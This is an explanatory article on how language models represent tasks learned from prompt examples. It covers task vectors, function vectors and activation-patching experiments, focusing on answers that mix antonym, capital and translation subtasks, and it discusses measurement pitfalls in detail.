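# How language models keep several in-context tasks separate within one answer

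## In-context tasks and the vectors that carry them

Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without instructions or further training. Usually one task covers the whole answer, but an answer can also involve several. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave open-weight models prompts made of lines such as `Q: upper, Greece, artists A: lower, Athens, artistes`. The first word of the answer is the antonym of "upper", the second is the capital of Greece, and the third is "artists" in French. No word in the line names any of these tasks. A model that gets eight such lines and then three new words has to switch tasks twice within a very short answer, with only a comma between answer words.

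When a language model performs several tasks in one answer, it might fix the whole sequence of tasks before the first word, or it might work out each task when its turn comes. Researchers can test this because they found in 2023 that they could extract something very like a task from one run of a model and insert it into another.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So when the model produces "Athens", its input already includes "lower" and the comma after it.

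Inside, the tokens pass through a stack of layers. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model that several of these experiments use, has 32. At each layer the model holds one vector for each token (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B), and this vector is the token's hidden state. Each layer adds to it. If h_ℓ is the hidden state of the last token after layer ℓ, then

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_(ℓj)

where m_ℓ is the output of a small network that works on that token alone and a_(ℓj) is the output of the j-th attention head. An attention head gives a weight to each earlier token and brings over information from the ones with high weights. Attention is the only route by which information gets from one token to another, and it runs in one direction: the hidden state at a colon can carry traces of the examples before it but nothing of the answer after it. From the last token's hidden state at the final layer, the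 model computes the probabilities for the next token.

In in-context learning, a model infers a task from examples in the prompt and performs it without changing its weights. A few-shot prompt includes worked examples, while a zero-shot prompt contains only the query. Because the weights stay fixed, whatever the model has extracted from the examples must be in the hidden states of the prompt's tokens. Researchers can therefore study what the model has learned by asking which token and layer hold that information.

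### The task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the examples shrink to a single vector. Their prompts looked like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the right continuation is "Yellow". Write S for the examples, x for the query and T for the model. Their hypothesis is that

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

A is whatever the model does to turn the examples S into θ. The function f applies the rule to the query x using θ, without access to the examples. An ordinary run doesn't separate A from f, because every layer can attend to both S and x. The experiment therefore uses two runs, one for each.

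1. They wrote a few-shot prompt that ended in a dummy query ("Plum", say) and an arrow. The dummy keeps the real query out of θ. They also tried blocking attention to the query instead, and that performed poorly.
2. They saved the hidden state of the last arrow at some intermediate layer L. This is θ, the task vector.
3. They ran the model on a zero-shot prompt, just the real query and an arrow, and at layer L they overwrote the arrow's hidden state with θ. Overwriting a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another is called patching. The layers above L then finish the job with θ and the query, and there are no examples left to consult.
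4. They repeated this for different values of L on a development set and kept the best. In the three LLaMA models the best layer lay at a similar intermediate depth, although the models differ a good deal in size.

The arrow here is a separator, a format token that comes just before an answer. In Li and colleagues' prompts, the separator is the colon after "A".

Hendel and colleagues tried the procedure on 18 tasks and seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Patching kept around 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, against 10–20% for the zero-shot prompt alone. The three tasks in the opening example are all among the 18, and for LLaMA 13B the accuracies were:

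| Task | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with task vector | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The middle column shows the restored accuracy, which most later experiments depend on. The averages hide some weak cases. On English-to-Spanish translation with Pythia 2.8B, few-shot accuracy was 0.76, but the task vector restored only 0.26. Restored accuracy can also exceed few-shot accuracy, as it did when GPT-J named the next letter of the alphabet (1.00 against 0.86).

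Hendel and colleagues also made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different examples and dummy queries. The vectors clustered by task, as expected if θ encodes the task and little else. Their main result is that θ is enough to recover most of the accuracy. This doesn't establish that an ordinary few-shot run relies on θ, though their test with conflicting examples suggests that it mostly does. A more important limitation here, which they acknowledge, is that every answer was a single token and the tasks were ones for which a single vector might plausibly be enough.

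### The function vector

In the same year, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) reached a similar idea in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Hendel and colleagues took the whole hidden state at one token, whereas Todd and colleagues tried to identify which attention heads had put the task information there.

For each head a, they averaged its output at the last token over many few-shot prompts for a task and called the average ā. They then built spoiled prompts, in which they shuffled the example answers so that no rule connected inputs to outputs. They ran the model on a spoiled prompt p̃, swapped in ā for that one head, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer y went up:

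effect of a = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Averaging this over tasks and prompts gives each head a score. They kept the 10 highest-scoring of 448 heads in GPT-J and the top 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. They added this vector to the last token's hidden state at a layer about a third of the way up the model.

A function vector is an average over many prompts, contains only what the selected heads contribute, and is added to the existing hidden state. A task vector is the full hidden state from one prompt, and it replaces the existing hidden state.

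Across six representative tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. GPT-J reached 83.2% with the capital-city vector, 48.2% with the antonym vector and 44.7% with the English–French vector. These figures aren't comparable with the accuracies in the table above. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model already answered correctly with ten examples, a filter Hendel and colleagues did not use, and the tasks and prompt formats also differ.

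*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly explains how the examples produce such a vector. For each example in turn, the researchers masked attention so that the final separator could draw on only that example and the query, then recorded the resulting function vector. A weighted sum of these vectors came very close to the vector from the full prompt (mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925), and adding the sum to a zero-shot prompt recovered most of the full vector's effect. When some examples fitted more than one rule, the heads gave more weight to those that fitted only one. The main results come from Gemma 2 2B, a small model.

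Researchers use these terms inconsistently. "Task vector" first meant a direction in a model's weights, and Hendel and colleagues borrowed the phrase. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "function vector" for both kinds of vector described here. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) attributes some contradictory results to different notions of a task vector. The difference between overwriting and adding can matter in practice. Li and colleagues got task vectors, but not function vectors, to work in Gemma 3 models, and they suspect the way those models scale their hidden states is the reason.

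### Three situations called "multiple tasks"

"Multiple tasks in context" can mean at least three things, and results about one don't transfer automatically to the others.

In the opening example, different positions in the answer require different tasks. Every example in the prompt shows the same sequence of antonym, capital and translation, so exactly one task is correct at each position. Each component task is a subtask, and Li and colleagues call the whole a mixed-generation task.

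Several tasks can also apply at the same position. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) shuffled together examples that gave a country's capital, its continent or its capitalised name. Any of the three could reasonably follow the next country in the prompt. Xiong and colleagues measured how the model divided its probability among these answers, and they call this division task superposition.

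The task can also change partway through the examples. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on numerical functions, then tested them on sequences that switched from a linear function to a quadratic one, or the reverse. They counted only the later function as correct and asked how long the earlier examples continued to make the predictions worse.

Spreading probability over several tasks' answers can be correct in one of these settings and wrong in another. A model that splits its probability between a capital and a continent reflects Xiong and colleagues' prompt quite faithfully, but putting probability on a capital at the first word of the antonym–capital–French answer is a mistake, because that word should be an antonym.

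### One vector for the whole answer, or one for each part

For the mixed answer there are two natural expectations, and both have something going for them before anyone runs the experiment.

On the first account, the model forms one vector at the colon before the answer, and that vector governs all three words. The model summarizes the examples at the colon, and each example contains the full three-part answer, so the summary could in principle contain the whole sequence. Later tokens can attend back to the colon for what they need. There is also some evidence that one vector can carry a compound instruction. Todd and colleagues took the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item and subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with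 32% when it was given ten examples of that task. But the same method reached only 7% for antonyms and 6% for French, and in every case the answer was a single item.

Todd and colleagues also found that GPT-J, when given the English–French vector, sometimes continued in French well past the one word it had to translate. But they added the vector again at every new token in those runs, so we can't tell from this result how far the effect of a single injection reaches.

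The second expectation is that the model forms the task information afresh before each part. Like the colon, the comma after "lower" comes just before an answer word, and the model can still attend to all the examples from there. Todd and colleagues found that their selected heads attend mainly to the example outputs. Heads of this kind could attend to the examples again at the comma and collect the capitals then, so the model would not need any information about capitals at the colon. Li and colleagues speculate that training may favour this arrangement, because setting up a task before it is needed uses capacity without any benefit.

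Patching can roughly distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers take the hidden state at the colon in a few-shot prompt, patch it into a zero-shot prompt, let the model write all three words and grade each word separately. If one vector governs the whole answer, the model should produce "Athens" and "artistes" about as reliably as "lower". If the model forms each task when it needs it, it should produce only "lower", because the zero-shot prompt has no examples from which to form the later tasks at the commas. Li and colleagues found results much closer to the second pattern in their mixed-generation tasks.

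A later subtask's information could also be split, with part at the colon and part at the comma. Li and colleagues use the term "task scope" for how much of an answer a given vector can govern, and scope can vary with the kind of answer. A failed patch is also weaker evidence than a successful one. If "Athens" does not come back, the colon may hold nothing about capitals, or it may hold something that one hidden state at one layer cannot transmit. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites later methods that combine hidden states from several layers and several arrows and work better than the original, so the second explanation remains plausible.

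## Measuring accuracy position by position

An experiment on mixed answers needs a score for each position as well as one for the whole answer. A patch that always restores "lower" but never "Athens" or "artistes" gets one word in three right, and so does a patch that restores each of the three words a third of the time, but these results would support quite different conclusions about the vector.

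### Accuracy at one position

Take N test queries, each with an answer of several output units. Write y_(ki) for the correct output at position i of query k, and ŷ_(ki) for what the model produced there. Accuracy at position i is the share of queries on which the two match:

A_i = (1/N) Σ_k 1[ŷ_(ki) = y_(ki)]

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers compute this under three conditions: zero-shot (call it Z_i), zero-shot with the vector put in (R_i, the restored accuracy at position i) and few-shot (F_i). The usual summary is the ratio

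ρ_i = R_i / F_i

Dividing by F_i is fair because the vector can't restore accuracy on the third task if the model can't do that task even with examples in the prompt.

The ratio does not subtract what the model manages without any vector. On Hendel and colleagues' antonym figures for LLaMA 13B, a vector that did nothing at all would still get a ratio of 0.24. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) gives a standard measure that takes the floor away. In the notation used here it is

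recovery_i = (R_i − Z_i) / (F_i − Z_i)

This recovery is 0 for a useless vector and 1 for a complete restoration, but it becomes unstable when F_i and Z_i are close together. For the antonym vector that Hendel and colleagues extracted, the ratio is 0.93 and the recovery 0.90. The choice between the two measures matters little when a patch works well, but more when it mostly fails, which is the case of interest at the later positions of a mixed answer.

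Li and colleagues report ratios averaged over all output units and also plot restored accuracy position by position. For the plots, they keep only queries that the model answered entirely correctly with eight examples. This makes F_i equal to 1 at every position, so R_i can be read directly as a ratio. But if the antonym task makes a model miss some capitals even with the examples present, the filter removes those queries. The plots are therefore a reasonable way to see how much a vector restores, but they can hide interference that occurs in ordinary runs.

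### An invented example

Every number in this table is made up. It compares two imaginary vectors, V and W, on the antonym–capital–French answer.

| Invented figures | Position 1 (antonym) | Position 2 (capital) | Position 3 (French) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few-shot | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Restored with V | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Restored with W | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

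V and W both average about 63% of few-shot accuracy. By position, V reaches 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90 of few-shot accuracy, while W reaches 0.65, 0.60 and 0.64. V restores the first and third tasks almost completely but loses the second, while W restores all three rather weakly. All-or-nothing grading of the full answer wouldn't help much either, because it would show that V gets at most 9% of answers completely right but not that it fails at position two.

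Studies of how much work a model gets through commonly report averages. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, average accuracy over all the problems in a prompt and separately examine where in the batch the errors occur.

### Interference and its controls

Interference needs a comparison. Let A_i(t | t) be accuracy on task t at position i when t fills all the other positions too, and A_i(t | u) the accuracy on t at the same position when other tasks fill the rest. Then

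interference_i(t) = A_i(t | t) − A_i(t | u)

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that accuracy at position two is 0.93 when few-shot prompts ask for three capitals in a row and 0.90 in the mixed answer. The interference is the difference, 0.03.

Repeating the same task serves as the baseline because it keeps the position and the number of words fixed, but it also gives the model more evidence. Eight example lines with three capitals each contain 24 country–capital pairs, whereas eight mixed lines contain only eight, and some of the 0.03 difference could come from that. A second baseline, the task alone with eight one-word examples, matches the mixed prompt in evidence but not in length. A loss that appears against both baselines is hard to attribute to either evidence or length.

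Li and colleagues have a same-task version for only two of the four subtasks in their mixed answers, antonym and product–company (naming the firm that makes a product), so capitals and French have no such baseline. The product–company version is also a slightly flawed control. In the example they print, the first and third answers are both "Apple", so a model that repeated its first answer at position three would be marked correct.

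Another control is to supply the correct earlier outputs. Without them, a mistake at position one may cause the next one. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of symbol sequences, states the arithmetic. If ε_i is the chance of an error at position i given that everything before it was right, then

P(whole answer correct) = (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2) … (1 − ε_n)

Supplying the correct outputs lets an experimenter measure each ε_i separately. It also removes any further errors that a wrong word causes in the words after it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that such errors occur. In its experiments, models received a dictionary of words and numbers and kept a running total, one word per turn. The experimenters then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in models of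 over 200 billion parameters that were almost perfectly accurate when the history contained no errors. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. The experiments included Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, the families that Li and colleagues use, but the effect was measured after many turns and may be small in a three-word answer.

*Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) applied this control to translation systems. Supplying the correct earlier words raised accuracy in both halves of the sentence. In English–German translation, the second half still scored below the first (8.36 against 9.43), so errors carried over from earlier words did not fully explain the decline.

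This control can mislead in patched runs because the pair "upper" and "lower" is itself an example of the antonym task. Supplying "lower" therefore gives the model an example of the right task if the answer requires more antonyms, but of the wrong task if it requires a capital next. Running the zero-shot prompt with the same words supplied and no vector provides a floor that accounts for this. Free runs have a weaker version of the problem, since the first pair, as well as the vector, may help the model produce later antonyms.

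### The order of the tasks in Li and colleagues' experiment

Some tasks are harder than others, so each task should also appear at each position, ideally in every order. Li and colleagues have six mixed tasks. In the three two-part tasks, antonym, English–French and product–company each come first once and second once. The three-part tasks are less even:

| Subtask | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
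| Antonym | once | once | once |
| Country–capital | once | once | never |
| English–French | once | never | once |
| Product–company | never | once | once |

These three tasks are among the 24 ordered triples that four subtasks allow, so the average accuracy at each position covers a slightly different set of subtasks. For example, English–French replaces country–capital between position two and position three.

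In Hendel and colleagues' one-word experiments with LLaMA 13B, restored accuracy was 0.14 lower on French than on capitals, though there were no neighbouring tasks to cause the difference. Replacing capitals with French in a group of three tasks would therefore lower the average by about 0.05 even if position had no effect. Dividing by few-shot accuracy doesn't remove the difference, because the ratios (0.98 and 0.83) are about as far apart. These numbers come from a different model and prompt format, so they give only a rough size. Task order could easily produce a slope of a few points across positions, but not a drop from most answers right to almost none.

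The order also ties each task to a particular neighbour. When a capital comes second, it always follows an antonym, and when a company comes second in a three-part answer, it always follows a French word. If accuracy on capitals did fall at position two, the design couldn't separate the effect of following an antonym from the effect of following any other task.

### Missing information is not interference

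Suppose a vector taken from the three-capitals prompt restores accuracy to 0.85 at position two (another invented figure), where vector V restored it to 0.09. With these patched accuracies, the interference formula gives 0.76, compared with 0.03 from the few-shot runs.

In a few-shot run, the model can attend to eight examples of the capital task throughout the answer, so any loss of accuracy occurs even though the information is available. A patched run has no examples. If the patched hidden state contains nothing about capitals, accuracy at position two drops to the zero-shot level without any conflict between tasks, so the 0.76 should not be called interference.

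Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching from a working run into a broken one tests whether a hidden state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching from a broken run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other. If the model needs information about capitals from both the colon and the comma, patching either one alone into a zero-shot prompt will restore nothing, and an experimenter will wrongly conclude that neither carries the information. If either one is enough by itself, overwriting the colon in a few-shot run will change nothing, because the comma still provides the information.

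Interference is best measured in few-shot runs without patching, by changing only the neighbouring tasks. To test whether the colon affects position two, one could take its hidden state from an antonym–continent–French prompt and patch it into an antonym–capital–French prompt, leaving the examples in place. If "Europe" then appears where "Athens" should be, the colon carries information about the second task. The two prompts should differ as little as possible, since a patch can only reveal the effects of differences between them. Hendel and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with one-word answers, injecting the vector for one task into a prompt full of examples of another.

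An intermediate design gives the comma its own vector. Information about both tasks is then at least partly present, so any remaining loss of accuracy could be due to interference, but an incomplete vector would explain it equally well.

### What the wrong answers look like

The wrong answers themselves can help to separate the two explanations. Consider an answer whose first word is a French translation and whose second is an antonym. For the query "liberal, heavy" the correct output is "libéral, light". At position two the model might instead produce any of these:

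| Output at position two | What the model did | Most natural reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lourd | Translated the second word into French | The first task is still in force |
| heavy | Copied the input | No particular task is in force |
| nothing | Stopped after "libéral" | The vector covered a one-word answer |
| weightless | Gave an antonym that is not on the answer list | The right task, marked wrong |

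In a few-shot run, "lourd" is close to direct evidence of interference, because the prompt included antonym examples and the model answered in French anyway. After a patch it is weaker evidence, because the vector may contain only the French task, leaving the model no other task to apply. One check is to patch in a vector from a prompt with only French examples. If "lourd" appears just as often, the vector from the mixed prompt probably adds little about the antonym task. Copied inputs and early stops are clearer signs of missing information.

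This works only for inputs that both tasks can handle. "Greece" has no antonym, so if the model carried the antonym task over to position two, its answer there would not be recognisable as an antonym. Copying can also go unnoticed because some English words, such as "table", are spelled the same in French.

A simple version of this sorting already exists for one-task prompts. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) overwrote hidden states in a prompt for one task with averages from another task. They called an output "transfer" if it was correct for the task the averages came from, "preserve" if it was correct for the original task, and "malformed" if it was neither. They also tried random and misplaced hidden states, to check whether any disturbance would produce transfer. Random ones produced none. They claim the same for correct hidden states put at shuffled positions,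 but their table shows 55% transfer in that condition for their best pair of tasks, compared with 95% without shuffling. The samples are small (20 prompts for these controls). For a mixed answer, "malformed" would also need to be split, because it includes both the copies and the early stops.

Exact-match scoring gives a zero to every row of the table above. Li and colleagues use it throughout and acknowledge that it underestimates accuracy on antonyms and translations, which often have several good answers. Questions about capitals usually have only one, so the penalty varies by subtask, which adds to the problem with the order.

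Strict scoring can also make a change of style look like a loss of ability. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) reports that a model answered a question about a picture with "yes" after other picture questions, but with "Yes, the leaves are large" after text-only ones. GPT-4.1-mini's average answer on one such benchmark grew from 1.69 words to 3.69. In the leaves example, the earlier task affected the answer, but the model could still answer the question.

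Even with better grading, accuracy misses changes in probability that don't change the model's top answer. A vector might raise the probability of "light" from one in ten thousand to one in five, but accuracy stays at zero if another word is still more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between the log-probabilities of named answers, here "light" and "lourd", which would show the change. They warn that this difference can also grow when a patch lowers the probability of the wrong answer without raising that of the right one, so it helps to check each probability separately.

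## Antonym, capital and translation in one answer

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied where in a prompt a model holds a usable representation of its task, and mixed answers were one part of that work. They used the pre-trained versions of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Each of their 30 tasks has up to 512 question–answer pairs (country–capital has 197).

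The researchers followed Hendel and colleagues' patching method, using the last colon of 8-shot prompts. To choose a layer for each model and task, they set aside up to 50 queries and tried every third layer in the two smaller Gemma models and every sixth in the largest. They tested on the remaining queries. When the answer had several words, they still patched only the colon, and the model wrote the rest on its own.

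The effect of the patch doesn't fade as the answer gets longer, because the colon's hidden state stays changed and every later token can attend to it in the layers above the patched one.

For one-word answers, the colon summarizes the examples well. Li and colleagues made vectors from prompts with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples. In the Gemma models, restored accuracy rose roughly in step with few-shot accuracy on 11 of the 14 simple tasks, including antonyms, capitals, French and product–company. The three exceptions were counting colours, counting fruit and picking the middle word of five. In Qwen3, even a 32-example vector failed to recover more than half of few-shot accuracy on some tasks, including English–French, at any model size. A missing French word at position three of a mixed answer in Qwen3 is therefore weak evidence that the position caused the failure.

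### Three kinds of long answer

The longer tasks fall into three groups, all with the same comma-separated format.

| Kind of answer | Query | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One task repeated (antonym × 3) | fall, everybody, intact | rise, nobody, broken |
| List operation (reverse) | donut, sad, who | who, sad, donut |
| List operation (shift) | piano, cougar, jackfruit | cougar, jackfruit, piano |
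| List operation (first, middle, last) | dolphin, beyond, curtain, pillow, intuitive | dolphin, curtain, intuitive |
| Mixed | Gambia, heavy, Game & Watch | Banjul, light, Nintendo |

Across many of the longer tasks, Li and colleagues found that restored accuracy fell with each successive output word, even on queries that the model answered entirely correctly with eight examples. The fall was gentler when the answer repeated one task or when it reversed or shifted a list, and a single colon vector was often enough for the model to produce part of the answer correctly. The fall was abrupt in answers that mixed tasks. Every model formed a strong vector for the first subtask but recovered almost no accuracy on the later ones. The same happened when the task was to pick the first, middle and last of five words, where the vector supported only the first pick.

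The researchers propose that each vector covers the smallest piece of the task that makes sense by itself, which they call a minimal task scope. Reversing a list is one operation, however many words it takes. Finding an antonym and naming a capital are unrelated, so the model represents them separately and at different times.

This fits most of the results, but the text the model has already written could also explain many of them. In the shift task, once the model has written "cougar", each correct word before the last is the next word of the query. A reversal is also easy to continue once it has begun. In the repeated antonym task, "fall" and "rise" together form an example of the right task. But after "dolphin", the natural word to copy is "beyond" while the correct one is "curtain", and after "Banjul", nothing in the text suggests that an antonym should follow. So the tasks that a colon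 vector carries through to the end are largely those in which a correct first word makes the rest easy to predict. If that is the reason, the vector may supply little more than the first word even in the repeated and list tasks, and its scope would be narrower than the averages suggest.

One position can apparently hold two tasks when the next output needs both, so the number of tasks alone is probably not what limits the colon vector. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) covers composite tasks in which the second step works on the result of the first, so both contribute to the same answer. The researchers averaged hidden states from composite prompts and patched them into zero-shot prompts for each step alone. Transfer strength averaged 0.66 over 15 composite tasks and four models, although some vectors supported the first step well and the second only weakly. The antonym–capital–French answer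 differs from these tasks because its next output needs only one task.

### Patching the commas

If the colon vector is good for one word, the model must get the capital task from somewhere else, and the comma after "lower" is the obvious candidate. Li and colleagues tested it by patching the commas in zero-shot runs. In one condition they inserted the colon's hidden state from an 8-shot prompt. In the other they inserted the hidden state of the matching comma, so the comma before the capital in the few-shot prompt went to the comma before the capital in the zero-shot run. They graded the word right after the patched comma and, separately, any output that remained. These are the accuracies, averaged over the mixed tasks:

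| Model | Colon vector: next output | Colon vector: remaining output | Comma vector: next output | Comma vector: remaining output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.455 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.295 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.413 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.198 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.293 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.248 | 0.016 |

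The comma vector restored the next word on roughly 20 to 46% of queries, while the colon vector almost never did. Like the colon vector, the comma vector had little effect beyond the output right after it, and accuracy on the remaining output never exceeded 1.6%. A sub-task vector is a hidden state of this kind, taken from a separator inside the answer, that restores only the output that follows. Larger models did not do better, and the smallest Gemma model scored highest. Li and colleagues note that the result agrees with an earlier experiment in which models filled in JSON records, a format made of named fields.

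In the colon columns, accuracy never exceeded 0.4%, even though placing the colon's hidden state directly at the comma removes the need to fetch anything. This is evidence against one version of the single-vector account, in which the colon holds the whole sequence of tasks and the model only fails to fetch the later ones when it reaches the comma.

These columns don't rule out that the colon contains some information about capitals. The colon vector contains the first task in a form ready for use. If the model applied that task to the second word, it would score zero even if the vector also contained a weaker trace of the later task. The table omits accuracy at an unpatched comma, so readers can't tell whether the colon vector does nothing at the comma or pushes the model towards the wrong task.

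Another possibility is that a colon vector works only at a colon, though the evidence is mildly against this, at least for Qwen3. In another set of tests, Li and colleagues patched the hidden state of the answer colon into other format tokens of a zero-shot prompt. In the Qwen3 models, patching at several of those tokens restored the task to some degree. The tested tokens did not include the commas inside an answer, so the comparison is indirect.

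### Why the colon and comma may work together

Even the matching comma vector restored less accuracy than Li and colleagues got by patching a single-task vector into a prompt with a one-word answer. They infer that the full representation of a later subtask may combine information at the colon and the comma.

In a few-shot run, the comma after "lower" can attend to a colon that has drawn on eight examples. In the patched run, the comma has a hidden state from a few-shot prompt, but the colon before it is in a zero-shot prompt, with no examples to draw on. If the colon normally contributes something to the second word, the patched run lacks it. That contribution could be the capital task itself, or just information such as the fact that the answer is a series of different tasks, or which of the three comes next.

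The table doesn't test this directly, because it covers one kind of patch at a time. A direct test would patch the colon and the comma together and check whether accuracy rises from 0.455 towards the single-task figure. In the comma-only results, the 4B Gemma model got the next word right on nearly half the queries with no few-shot information at the colon, so the colon's contribution can't have been essential for those queries.

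The shortfall may also have more mundane explanations. In the zero-shot run, some word has to come before the comma. If the model wrote that word without help, it was probably wrong. If the researchers supplied the correct word, the model saw an example of a different task from the one it had to do next. One-word answers avoid both problems. The comma's hidden state may also carry traces of the answer word before it in the source prompt, which are of no use in the new prompt. Strict grading doesn't explain the shortfall, since exact matching was also used for the single-task figures.

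The mix of tasks probably also accounts for some of the gap between the two families, because French vectors work badly in Qwen3 even for one-word answers. It is unlikely to account for all of the gap, since only two of the nine outputs that follow a comma in the six mixed tasks are French words. The other seven are three antonyms, three companies and one capital.

All of these low figures come from runs without examples, so they reflect missing information and not interference between the tasks.

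### Which task it is, and how to do it

A hidden state may contain enough information to identify the task in a prompt without being able to make a model perform that task. Li and colleagues measured these two properties separately at five format tokens that occur in every example: "Q", the colon after it, the new line before "A", "A", and the colon after that.

The researchers measured the first by training linear classifiers. A linear classifier computes a score for each candidate task, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and outputs the task with the highest score. The candidates were the 11 simple tasks on which the colon vector worked well, so guessing would be right about 9% of the time. A quarter of the hidden states were kept back for testing. The researchers measured the second by patching each token's hidden state onto the same token of a zero-shot prompt and checking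 whether this restored accuracy, again searching for the best layer. The classifier accuracies below come from layer 29 of the 27B Gemma model, the layer that most often gave the best task vectors.

| Token | Classifier names the task | Patching restores the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q | 0.950 | hardly ever |
| Colon after Q | 0.998 | hardly ever |
| New line before A | 0.994 | hardly ever |
| A | 0.937 | hardly ever |
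| Colon after A | 0.994 | for most tasks |

Classifier accuracy was somewhat lower in places but never fell below 0.74 at any token or layer reported for the Gemma models. Patching from the first four tokens restored almost nothing on most tasks. Exceptions included product–company, picking the colour from a list of two animals and a colour, picking the first of five words, and some of the longer answers.

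A classifier can score well just by detecting what kind of words the examples contain. Every example of the capital task contains a country, so a hidden state that encodes the presence of nearby countries is enough to identify the task. To address this, the researchers also ran the test on nine list operations that share one vocabulary, so the words don't reveal the task. They then trained classifiers on only the first four tokens and applied them to the colon after "A". These classifiers were right 74.5% of the time on the list operations, against about 3% for guessing, and made no errors on the other tasks. The signal that identifies a task therefore looks much the same at the colon as at tokens where patching fails.

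The identifying signal at the colon overlaps only partly with the information in the transferable vector. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the 20 directions in which the transferable vectors vary most, then measured how much of the identifying signal lies along them. The share was 40 to 60% for the simpler tasks and 10 to 25% for most of the list operations.

The researchers describe the identifying signal as inert, which is a fair description of their patching results. But a failed patch at "Q" doesn't show that the model doesn't use the hidden state there. When the researchers moved the hidden state of the colon after "Q" to the colon after "A", it helped restore some tasks, depending on the model. The model computes that hidden state before it sees the query, so some usable information seems to be available earlier than "just-in-time" implies.

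The distinction explains how two results for mixed answers can both be true. The classifiers perfectly identified some mixed tasks, including antonym followed by product–company, from the hidden state at the colon before the answer. That state therefore differs between "antonym, then company" and other tasks, including a plain antonym. Yet when it is patched into a zero-shot prompt, the model produces the antonym but not the company.

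### The antonym vector when other tasks follow

The same distinction shows up in the vectors themselves. In the 27B Gemma model, Li and colleagues compared colon vectors from four tasks that all begin with an antonym: a single antonym, three antonyms in a row, an antonym followed by a company, and the antonym–capital–French answer. In each case, the model must next give the opposite of the first word. When plotted, the vectors lay close together but formed separate clusters. If they contained only that next step, they should have been indistinguishable.

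The prompts differ in length, which could account for some of the separation. A one-word query and a query of three words joined by commas should produce different internal states at the colon whatever the tasks are. Comparing three antonyms with antonym–capital–French is more informative because the two have the same number of words and the same first task. They differ in the second and third tasks, but also in vocabulary, since every antonym–capital–French query has a country in the middle.

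Li and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect general sensitivity to the wider context and may also convey information that helps to activate the later subtasks. The combination of colon and comma would need the second possibility to be true, because it gives the colon something to contribute. So far the only evidence is a plot. It was made with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other in two dimensions but distorts larger distances, so the plot can show that the clusters are separate but not how far apart they are or whether the difference affects the model's output. One could test for an effect by adding the difference between the two antonym vectors to the colon in a run where the comma is also patched, and checking whether more capitals come back.

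### One token and one layer

Most of these results depend on overwriting one hidden state at one layer. Li and colleagues call this their main limitation, because the method would miss a task representation spread over several tokens or layers. They also note that overwriting erases whatever earlier layers had stored at that token.

The search could also have picked a layer that suits the first subtask and missed a different layer that holds the rest. The scoring makes this somewhat less likely. For longer answers, accuracy is the average over all outputs, so a layer that restored the second and third words but not the first would normally have beaten one that restored only the first. But the search skipped two out of three layers in the smaller Gemma models and five out of six in the largest, and it could not find a representation that needs two layers at once.

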